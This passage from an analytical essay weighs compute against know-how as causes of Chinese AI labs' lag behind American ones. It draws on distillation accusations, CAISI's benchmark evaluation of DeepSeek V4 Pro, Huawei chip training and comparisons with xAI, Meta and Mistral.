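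Even if the counts are right, they measure how much the labs used Claude, not how much their models improved. An exchange is not always a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers the replies, keeping at least some for training. Anthropic also says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gives no figures.

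Lambert dismissed one part of the February accusations, the use of Claude in reinforcement learning, because the samples were very small. DeepSeek's count has since risen about eightyfold, which weakens that argument. His point about the work after the first stage of post-training doesn't depend on the counts. He also thought Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came too late to help K3, and scaling01 notes that Fable 5 launched only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3.

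The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The omission may be small in dollars. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000, or about 1% of DeepSeek's figure. But the omission matters because the answers contain the results of the teacher model's training, which cost far more than the answers did.

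Several Chinese labs probably distilled American models on a large scale, since Anthropic, OpenAI and three government agencies all say so, and the accounts are detailed. But nobody has publicly measured how much any particular Chinese model gained from distillation. Tighter defences against it, which have reportedly delayed some Chinese releases, may eventually make such a measurement possible.

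### Tuning to published tests

A lab can also raise its scores by training on problems that closely resemble those in well-known benchmarks, or on the problems themselves if they have leaked onto the internet. It can then report only the benchmarks on which it does well. Selective reporting doesn't change the model, but it also leads an analyst who relies on the lab's figures to overestimate the model.

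Moonshot's results for K3 show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. According to scaling01, the list included no tests of cyber-security, long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

CAISI designed its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to avoid both problems. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them by their results, and it included two that developers could not have studied. One is PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of unpublished abstract puzzles. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's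 own GPQA result to check that it had set the model up correctly.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
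| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

V4 Pro is close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but more than 30 points behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The mathematics scores are so near 100% that the gap in points understates the difference. On SMT, V4 Pro failed four times as often as GPT-5.5, which in odds is nearly as large a difference as on ARC-AGI-2.

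The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more informative because the two models score about the same on the first six benchmarks (V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%). V4 Pro is 16 points behind on PortBench and 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, as we would expect if DeepSeek had tuned it to familiar kinds of test. But V4 Pro is also 14 points behind on the cyber benchmark, which CAISI does not list as unseen, so it may just be worse at some kinds of work.

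The efficiency estimate depends heavily on which tests are used. With a tenfold compute gap and thirtyfold annual growth, the two-month lag implied by DeepSeek's own results would make DeepSeek 5.7 times as efficient as the leader. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag would make the two about equally efficient.

### The case against CAISI's method

Critics think CAISI's tests are unfair to V4 Pro. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports the complaint that secret benchmarks such as PortBench disadvantage open-weight models, because their developers can't prepare for the tests. This objection is weak because the American developers couldn't prepare for PortBench either. A better objection is that outsiders can't check whether PortBench is a good test, so they have to trust a US government body that is comparing American models with a Chinese one. Committing to the benchmarks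 in advance doesn't help if the chosen benchmarks happened to favour American labs' strengths.

Another objection concerns token limits. CAISI allowed each model a million weighted tokens on PortBench and the cyber tasks, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. The limits were the same for every model, but one that writes longer answers is more likely to run out, and DeepSeek's V3.2 used five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 on some problems. CAISI says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of the limits. V4 Pro's cyber score is also an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

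Live in the Future points out that the evaluation also left out long documents, images and languages other than English. The measured lag depends on which fields are tested, and tests of long documents might have improved V4 Pro's position because it can take in a million tokens at once.

These objections make the eight-month figure less certain, but they don't make the two-month one credible. Epoch AI uses a different set of benchmarks and also scores V4 Pro within a point of GPT-5.

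### Do the weak areas reveal the cause?

A shortage of compute may affect a model differently from a shortage of know-how. Factual knowledge is the most promising place to look for a difference, because larger models store more facts. The distilled Qwen models fit this pattern, since their GPQA scores fell much faster than their MATH scores as the models got smaller. A follower whose models reasoned well but had little factual knowledge would probably be short of compute, although it might also have chosen to build small, cheap models or used poor data.

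V4 Pro doesn't clearly fit that description. It scored 90% on GPQA, against 91% for Opus 4.6, and CAISI did not test plain factual recall.

DeepSeek's weakness on long programming and cyber tasks could come from a lack of chips or a lack of know-how. Reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a lot of compute, because a million-token attempt uses at least a hundred times as much as a 10,000-token answer. It also takes skill to build realistic tasks and to judge whether the model has done them properly. Or DeepSeek may have cared less about these tasks than about others.

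GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same profile as V4 Pro. The two score within three points on PortBench, the cyber tasks, FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, and V4 Pro is somewhat better at mathematics. OpenAI has leading know-how, so a model can have this profile even when its maker doesn't lack know-how. The profile may just be typical of smaller or distilled models. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5.4 mini, so this is only weak evidence for the compute explanation.

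Changes over time are also hard to interpret. scaling01 found that since about August to October 2025, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, and considered whether distillation was the reason. The Chinese labs could also have improved faster because catching up is easier than leading, because they are training for the abilities that the index tests, or because the two fastest-improving Chinese labs were lucky.

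### When efficiency does point to know-how

Before treating a follower's efficiency as know-how, an analyst should use scores from tests that were chosen in advance and that neither side could have trained on, and check whether a larger token limit changes the result. The analyst should then give the efficiency estimate as a range that allows for compute saved by distillation. For V4 Pro, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and a tenfold compute gap imply that DeepSeek is about as efficient as the leader. If distillation cut the compute DeepSeek needed by a factor of two to four, its own methods are two to four times less efficient than that estimate suggests, which is equivalent to about two to five months of lag. The tenfold gap is rough, and the saving could be smaller if Lambert is right that distillation matters less than it did.

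The most convincing evidence of know-how is work that a teacher model's answers couldn't have supplied. DeepSeek could not have learned from Claude's or GPT-4o's text how to use its cluster of 2,048 chips as well as Meta used its much larger one. R1-Zero is good evidence that DeepSeek could teach a model to reason without a teacher. A similar result from a newer model would be less convincing, because the internet now contains a lot of other models' reasoning, and Beren doubts that anyone can remove all of it from the training data. The best test of an individual method is for another lab to train the same model on the same data with and without it, and measure the difference.

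A follower also can't distil an ability that no other model has yet. K3's first place in front-end programming is therefore some evidence that Moonshot has know-how of its own. So is its ability to write fast GPU code, which scaling01 rates as level with Fable 5's. But both skills are narrow, and no Chinese model has yet led Epoch's broad index.

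## Can a shortage of chips cause a shortage of know-how?

A lab that is short of chips today may be short of know-how later, because labs find better methods partly by running experiments, which require chips. In the formula, compute and know-how are separate causes of the lag, so it leaves out this effect.

How fast a lab's efficiency grows depends on three things:

growth of A = f(K, H, S)

K is the lab's experiment compute, H is its number of researchers, and S is what it learns from others through papers, new staff and rivals' products. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more exact version that leaves out S:

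dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, H)^λ

The left side is the rate at which efficiency rises. F combines compute and researchers into a single amount of research effort. λ is 1 or less, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. φ is below 1 if improvements get harder to find as methods get better, and θ is a constant.

Whether a shortage of chips causes a shortage of know-how depends largely on how easily researchers can replace chips in F. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is well above 1, a lab can make up for running fewer experiments by hiring more researchers to choose them more carefully. If σ is close to 0, extra researchers add little without extra chips to test their ideas.

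Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, by measuring how far the labs shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58 when they measured K in FLOP, and −0.10 when they measured it as the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its latest models. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but −0.10 is not statistically different from 0.

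Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight, and a follower has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute. If σ is 2.58, the follower achieves 46% of the leader's research effort and could match the leader with 2.5 times as many researchers. If σ is 0, it achieves 10%, and adding researchers would not help.

The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute, so they relied on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Epoch AI's finding that labs use most of their compute for experiments makes that assumption doubtful.

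### A two-year example

Suppose the leader and the follower start with the same know-how and don't learn from each other, but the leader has ten times the compute, both for experiments and for final runs. As in the earlier worked example, the leader's efficiency grows sixfold a year and its effective compute thirtyfold. The follower's efficiency doubles half as often as the leader's, which is roughly what the higher estimate of σ implies, so it grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, a year.

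| | Compute gap | Know-how gap | Months of lag from compute | Months of lag from know-how | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 10× | none | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| End of year 1 | 10× | 2.4× | 8.1 | 3.2 | 11.3 |
| End of year 2 | 10× | 6× | 8.1 | 6.3 | 14.4 |

An analyst who measured both gaps at the end of year 1 would attribute 72% of the lag to compute and 28% to know-how. The measurements would be correct, but the shortage of chips caused the entire lag, including the part attributed to know-how.

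Chinese labs have mostly been five to eight months behind in 2026, whereas the follower in the example would be more than 17 months behind after three years. Either the compute gap is smaller than tenfold, experiment compute matters less than the example assumes, or something such as copying keeps closing the know-how gap.

### How much compute does a new method need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on experiment compute. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. The transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. Nine innovations took almost no compute, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently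 and need only short tests. Some of those tests still needed a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a lab could have developed with limited compute. A cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a hardware limit of eight H100s. Chinese labs have far more than that, so he concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow their progress in algorithms.

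But most of the innovations that fit under the cap are old. Excluding those that took almost no compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, compared with one of the ten from before 2022. A follower can read about the old methods, so the recent ones better indicate how much compute it takes to keep up. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 and thinks caps at that level could slow progress.

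DeepSeek had enough compute to develop even the recent innovations, five of which it developed in V3 itself. The experiments in DeepSeek's papers used 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, about a sixth of V3's training compute. V3's cluster could have run them in nine days.

However, the papers leave out most of the failed experiments. If DeepSeek used ten times as much compute on all its attempts as on the experiments it published, the total would be 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than V3's training used and would take the same cluster about three months. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many ideas a lab can try, though it doesn't stop the lab from developing any particular method. Barnett's data also exclude post-training and everything closed labs have kept secret.

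The gap in compute for experiments may be wider than the gap in total compute, because labs also have to serve customers. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had one to two orders of magnitude more compute than Chinese ones. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took up the vast majority of their compute. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve customers, while the follower has 10 and uses 8. The leader then has 25 times as much left for research and training, but only ten times as much in total.

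Lin knew Alibaba's situation first-hand, but he gave no measurements, and his estimate of the gap ranges from tenfold to a hundredfold. Zhipu and MiniMax are in a different position from Alibaba, since they use most of their compute for experiments.

### Small experiments can miss good methods

A lab with fewer chips also has to run smaller experiments. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this makes some improvements harder to find, because a method that helps a lot in large runs may help little, or even do harm, in small ones. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms raised efficiency about 3,360-fold for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but perhaps only 20-fold for one trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. A lab that could test only at the smaller scale would have missed most of the benefit.

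It is less clear that this separates American and Chinese labs today. The gains that grow with scale come from just two changes that have been public for years: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues also removed several later refinements to the transformer together and found that their combined benefit was about the same at every size tested. A lab with few chips could find and use improvements of that kind. But the experiments were too small to show much about methods that only start to matter at the scale of V3.

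*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work better at large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such methods. A lab that expected to stay small might look for different ones.

### Does scarcity make labs more efficient?

According to Epoch AI, a shortage of chips might improve know-how because a lab with little compute has a strong incentive to try risky methods that could save a lot of it. A lab with enormous training runs loses more when a risky method fails. One example is multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that stores a compressed record of earlier tokens so that the model needs less memory when it writes long answers.

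Developing a method that saves compute can itself take a lot of compute. The attention design took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP by Barnett's count, the third-highest figure among the 36 innovations. But V3's cluster could have done the work in under three days.

Research topics in China also shifted after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found more emphasis on compressing models and on running and adapting them efficiently. The paper presents this as an association. It is hard to infer more because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, which changed research priorities everywhere. Most of these topics also concern adapting and running finished models with fewer resources, which does little to improve performance per training FLOP.

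Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees that scarcity has encouraged risk-taking. eWeek reports that he called Chinese labs experts at getting the most from few GPUs, but thought they lacked the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". He may mean a different kind of risk than Epoch AI does. A lab with few chips has good reason to make a known method use less compute, but may not have enough chips for a large test of an unproven one.

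Chips may also not be the main limit on research. In *The Main Resource Is the Human*, a 2023 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, AI researchers tended to see talent as a bigger constraint than compute. That finding is now mostly out of date, because if leading training runs grew fivefold a year, they would have grown more than a hundredfold in three years.

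The leading American labs also have an advantage in talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000–200,000, a roughly twofold difference after adjusting for living costs. Researchers may also prefer to work where they can run large experiments. If so, a shortage of chips would reduce H as well as K.

### Can copying close the gap?

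A follower doesn't have to discover everything itself. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

Epoch AI argues that neither innovation nor copying is enough to overcome a tenfold compute gap, because both also help the leader. Compute-rich labs developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They can also read Chinese papers, and researchers move in both directions. If a new method makes both sides twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times the effective compute. A follower that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving.

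This is right about compute, since copying doesn't give a follower any more chips. But it underestimates what copying can do about know-how, because a follower that is behind has more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from it. Suppose the follower can adopt each of the leader's methods after a delay of m months. If the leader's efficiency grows sixfold a year, the know-how gap can never be larger than what the leader gains in that time:

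know-how gap ≤ 6^(m/12)

With a seven-month delay, the gap can't exceed 2.8×, or 3.7 months of lag. With a three-month delay, it can't exceed 1.6×, or 1.6 months. In the two-year example, a seven-month delay would keep the total lag below 12 months, whereas it would otherwise reach 14.4 months and continue to grow.

So copying can stop a know-how gap from growing without closing the compute gap. That fits the roughly stable Chinese lag, but distillation could have the same effect. Epoch AI attributes the stability to a compute gap that has stayed about the same. Nobody has measured how long the most important methods take to copy, though tacit knowledge probably takes longest. American labs publish little about their newest models, while many Chinese labs describe theirs in detail, so American labs may be able to copy faster than Chinese ones.

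### When training on Huawei's chips fails

A chip gap and a know-how gap are hardest to tell apart when a lab has chips but can't train on them. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek then could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model, even with Huawei engineers on site. SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, based on the same report, attributes the failure to unstable chips, slower chip-to-chip connections than Nvidia's, and worse software.

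Other teams have since reported successes:

| Model | What the developers report | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | All training | 50,000 Chinese-made processors |
| China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro | A post-training run by Huawei and several research institutes | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs |

China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) describes LongCat, and Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (2026) describes the V4 Pro run. Neither gives the chips' utilisation, so outsiders can't tell how well the runs went. Meituan used 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek had in V3's cluster, and a run with that many chips can succeed even if it uses them very inefficiently.

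China Telecom's work shows how much skill can speed up training on the same chip. According to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*, its engineers designed the model around the 910C, which is good at multiplying large matrices but weaker at other calculations and short of fast memory. They used 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. They also found a way to avoid dividing the layers among groups of chips that have to wait for each other, which made it another 16% faster. Together, the two changes would make training about 28% faster.

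Better engineering cannot raise a chip's peak speed, though. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* cites Chinese press estimates that 60,000 Ascend 910Cs match 30,000 H100s, which would make a 910C about half as powerful as an H100.

Skill can make up for more of the difference in hardware in inference than in training. MiniMax says its M4 model produces as many tokens per second on each Ascend 950DT as smaller models do on each Nvidia GB300. The Ascend has only 13% of the GB300's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*, but half its memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a model is generating text. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show that the chip would do as well in training.

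A shortage of chips can cause a shortage of skill if it forces a lab to use chips its engineers don't know well. Suppose that in 2025 DeepSeek had to use Huawei chips with half the peak speed of Nvidia's, and achieved only half its usual utilisation on them. It would get a quarter of the useful compute per chip, which is equivalent to 4.9 months of lag if effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. Giving it the same number of Nvidia chips would remove the whole lag, because its engineers already know how to use them. Learning to use Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's would remove 2.4 months. By this reckoning, chips account for 100% of the lag and skill for 50%, and the shares overlap because switching to Nvidia chips would also remove the skill problem.

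In 2025, DeepSeek was better described as short of chips than as short of know-how. It had already trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s, so a supply of those chips would have solved its problem at once. Hiring engineers from OpenAI might not have solved it, because much of the missing skill is specific to Huawei's hardware. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* cites a Chinese research academy as saying that moving models between chip platforms is costly.

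But a lab can still learn a skill that it lacks because of a chip shortage. The successes of 2026 suggest that better software and engineering solved part of the problem. The chips may have improved too, though, and the reports don't say which Ascend chip DeepSeek tried. DeepSeek's reported plan to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 would be a better test, if it goes ahead. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says the training could take place in 2027.

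### What a split can mean

When one shortage causes another, there is no single correct way to divide the lag between them. An analyst can still ask how much of the lag would disappear if the follower caught up in only one respect, and how soon. In the two-year example, the follower is 11.3 months behind at the start of year 2. The table shows what happens if it then gets the leader's compute or the leader's know-how:

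| What the follower gets | Lag once it has trained a new model | Lag a year later | Reduction after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3 months | 14.4 months | none |
| As much compute as the leader, from then on | 3.2 months | 3.2 months | 11.3 months |
| The leader's current know-how, once | 8.1 months | 11.3 months | 3.2 months |
| All the leader's know-how, as it develops | 8.1 months | 8.1 months | 6.3 months |

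For simplicity, the second column ignores the time needed to train the new model. Equal compute closes most of the lag as soon as the follower has trained that model, but a year later the follower still lacks the know-how it failed to develop in year 1. After a single transfer of know-how, the follower falls behind again because it still runs fewer experiments. Permanent access to the leader's know-how prevents that, but leaves a lag of 8.1 months that comes directly from having less compute for final runs.

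After a year, equal compute reduces the lag by 11.3 months, and permanent access to know-how reduces it by 6.3. These reductions add up to 17.6 months, but the lag without either change would be only 14.4. The extra 3.2 months is the know-how gap that opens during year 2, which is counted twice because either change would prevent it.

How much the interaction matters depends mostly on how fast the follower can copy. If copying takes three months, know-how never accounts for more than 1.6 months of the lag, and the two causes are nearly independent. If copying takes a year or more, a chip shortage can create a know-how gap that long outlasts the shortage. The Chinese lag has been steady, which suggests that copying has been fairly quick so far or that distillation has made up for slow copying.

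## What do labs with other mixes of chips and know-how show?

Chinese labs may differ from the leading American ones in both chips and know-how, so comparing the two groups can't easily separate the causes. A matched comparison takes two labs that are alike in either compute or efficiency but not both, so the whole gap in their effective compute comes from the one that differs. John Stuart Mill described this principle in 1843 as the method of difference. Finding two equally efficient labs is hard because nobody can observe know-how directly, so an analyst has to judge it from signs such as where a lab's researchers used to work.

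If compute determines how good a lab's models are, American labs with many chips should all be near the frontier, and the Chinese companies with the most chips should beat the smaller Chinese labs. If know-how determines it, a lab's rank should have little to do with how many chips it has.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index on 27 October. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of this version, which should make it harder for labs to tune their models to the index. *aa intelligence index* (Raschka, 2026) gives the version 5 score of Mistral, a French lab.

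| Lab and model | What is known about its compute | Under US chip controls? | Index v5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Spent over 10× as much as Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax combined in 2025 | No | 58 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Spent more than Anthropic in 2025 | No | 57 |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Compute-rich, according to Epoch AI | No | 50 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | Yes | 46 |
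| DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash | About 20,000 H800s and H100s, by an older SemiAnalysis estimate | Yes | 32 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Spent less than a tenth as much as Anthropic in 2025 | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Relatively compute-poor, according to Epoch AI | No | 26 |

The three compute-rich labs score highest, as the compute explanation predicts. But Mistral, which can buy any chip it can afford, scores below all three Chinese labs. Moonshot and DeepSeek are both under the controls, yet they are 14 points apart, which is more than the 12 points between Moonshot and Anthropic.

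The order at the top changes quickly. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later took first place with a score of 65, overtaking a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

### xAI: many chips, uneven results

Elon Musk's xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI, is the obvious example of a lab with plenty of chips. In early November, its Colossus 2 AI data centre in Memphis was the world's largest. According to Epoch AI's data, reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), its computing power was equal to that of 1.11 million H100s. That is more than 500 times the computing power of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

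Musk's figures are similar to Epoch's. Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam* reports his claim that two of the buildings each hold 220,000 Nvidia GB300s set up for training. A GB300's peak speed is about two and a half times an H100's, so 440,000 of them would account for Epoch's whole figure.

Despite this, Grok 4.7 was behind several Chinese models in late November on one ranking by Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives Arena's scores for front-end programming. The scores are on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and a model that is d points ahead should win a share of votes equal to:

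p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Model | Developer | Arena score | Expected share of votes against Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1822 | 74% |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1752 | 66% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1683 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 1659 | 53% |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 1650 | 52% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 1642 | 50% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 1639 | – |
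| MiMo V2.6 Flash | Xiaomi | 1637 | 50% |

Grok 4.7 is level with a model from Xiaomi, which is best known for its phones. The gaps between Grok and the models from DeepSeek and Tencent are small enough to be mostly noise, but the gap with Alibaba's is too large for that.

This is only one skill, and xAI has done much better elsewhere. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on an older version of the index, two points behind the leader and just ahead of Kimi K3. Grok 4.3 had scored only 38, and Grok 4.5, released about a month before Grok 4.6, had scored 56. New chips, better methods or both could explain how xAI nearly caught up within a few releases.

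By November xAI was behind again, by Musk's own account. He said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "Not as good" as Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He said engineers had spent a lot of time cleaning the data that teaches the model to follow instructions, and that xAI had rewritten its software for reinforcement learning and inference. These are problems of know-how, and Musk didn't mention a shortage of chips. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but gave no benchmark results to support this.

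Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5 gives a rough estimate of xAI's know-how gap in 2025. The two models performed about equally well, but GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute and came out a month later. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a month's progress accounts for a factor of 1.16, which leaves OpenAI about 4.3 times as efficient as xAI. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a lab with that shortfall and no shortage of chips would be five months behind. That is roughly K3's lag at its release, so a shortage of know-how alone could produce a lag as long as the Chinese one, though this doesn't show that Chinese labs have such a shortage.

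xAI also has less compute for its own models than the size of Colossus 2 suggests. Tesla Mag notes that Google and Anthropic were already paying SpaceX for computing power in June. Lebanon24's *أكثر من 100 شركة تنضم إلى برنامج سبيس إكس للذكاء الفائق* attributes a surprise profit in SpaceX's AI business to such deals. Some of the chips in Memphis may therefore be improving or serving xAI's rivals' models. Colossus 2 is also only the largest single site, and other labs spread their compute over many. A lab that rents out its chips is presumably not desperate for more of them, but it may simply be short of money.

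### Meta: the same lab before and after a hiring spree

Meta can be compared with itself. It had plenty of chips throughout, but in 2025 it hired many researchers from its rivals.

Before that, Meta was using its compute inefficiently. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and did better on MMLU-Pro, the test used in the MIT study. If efficiency grows six- to tenfold a year, five months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6. The remaining difference implies that DeepSeek was four to five times as efficient as Meta. Distillation may have contributed to that, and so did Meta's choice of a design that uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, but choosing a design is part of know-how. DeepSeek had far fewer chips than Meta but was probably ahead in know-how, or at least in compute efficiency.

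Meta's Llama 4 was a disappointment in April 2025, and the company then recruited heavily for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A year later, Epoch AI still thought it was too early to judge the results. But by mid-July 2026, Meta's newer Muse models were within ten points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. In October, Muse Wonder Full scored highest of any model on GDP.pdf, one of the nine tests in version 5 of the index.

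The obvious explanation is that Meta lacked know-how and hired people who had it. If so, hiring them took about a year to show results, even though Meta could pay almost any salary. That is some evidence of how long tacit knowledge takes to transfer, though the year also includes setting up the new group and training its models.

While Meta was hiring, its compute also grew, as the large American technology companies built data centres on a scale that Epoch AI compares to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Reasoning models became standard in the same period, and Epoch AI says that learning to build them improved efficiency much more than most innovations do. Any lab that adopted the technique late would have improved sharply, whoever it had hired.

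Even a precise figure for Meta's efficiency gain would need adjusting for other labs' progress. Suppose a Muse model could match Llama 4 with a tenth of the compute a year later. The leaders' methods would have become six to ten times as efficient in the same year, so Meta would have narrowed its efficiency gap with them by at most a factor of 1.7.

The Meta case therefore shows fairly clearly that chips weren't enough, and less clearly that the new researchers supplied what was missing. It also shows that money can buy both chips and researchers. A Chinese lab without Meta's income would struggle to match its salaries even if it could buy any chip.

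### Mistral and Thinking Machines: no export controls, but less compute

Mistral faces no export controls and should have reasonable access to American know-how. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Epoch AI mentions researchers moving to Mistral from OpenAI. But Mistral Large 4 scored 26, 20 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 below both GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Mistral Large 4 is weakest in science. Raschka splits the index into four equally weighted fields, and the model scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general knowledge and reasoning, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A test of research tasks makes up 60% of the science score, and a set of hard physics problems makes up the other 40%. By the same calculation, Opus 5.5 scores about 60 in science and K3.1 Pro about 38. Mistral may have put more effort into the office work its customers pay for, or it may have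 lacked the compute for the long reinforcement learning runs that science tasks seem to need.

Mistral's position is evidence against the view that export controls alone explain the Chinese lag, because a lab can be just as far behind without them. A lack of compute could still explain the lag, since a company can be short of chips because the law stops it from buying them or because it can't afford them, and both apply to some Chinese labs. Hindustan Times points out that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't make a profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money. Without export controls, they still couldn't buy as many chips as Anthropic.

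But the comparison also fits a shortage of know-how at Mistral, or larger gains from distillation at Chinese labs. To rule these out, we would need to know that Mistral had less compute than Moonshot or Z.ai, not just than OpenAI.

Thinking Machines Lab is a purer case of know-how without a leading lab's compute, because former OpenAI executives and researchers founded it. If know-how were enough, we might expect the lab to be near the top, but its Inkling 2 Small is level with Grok 4.7 and MiMo V2.6 Flash on Arena's front-end ranking. Inkling 2 Small is much smaller than several of the models it is ranked against, though, so its position is weak evidence of the best its developers can do.

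### Large and small labs within China

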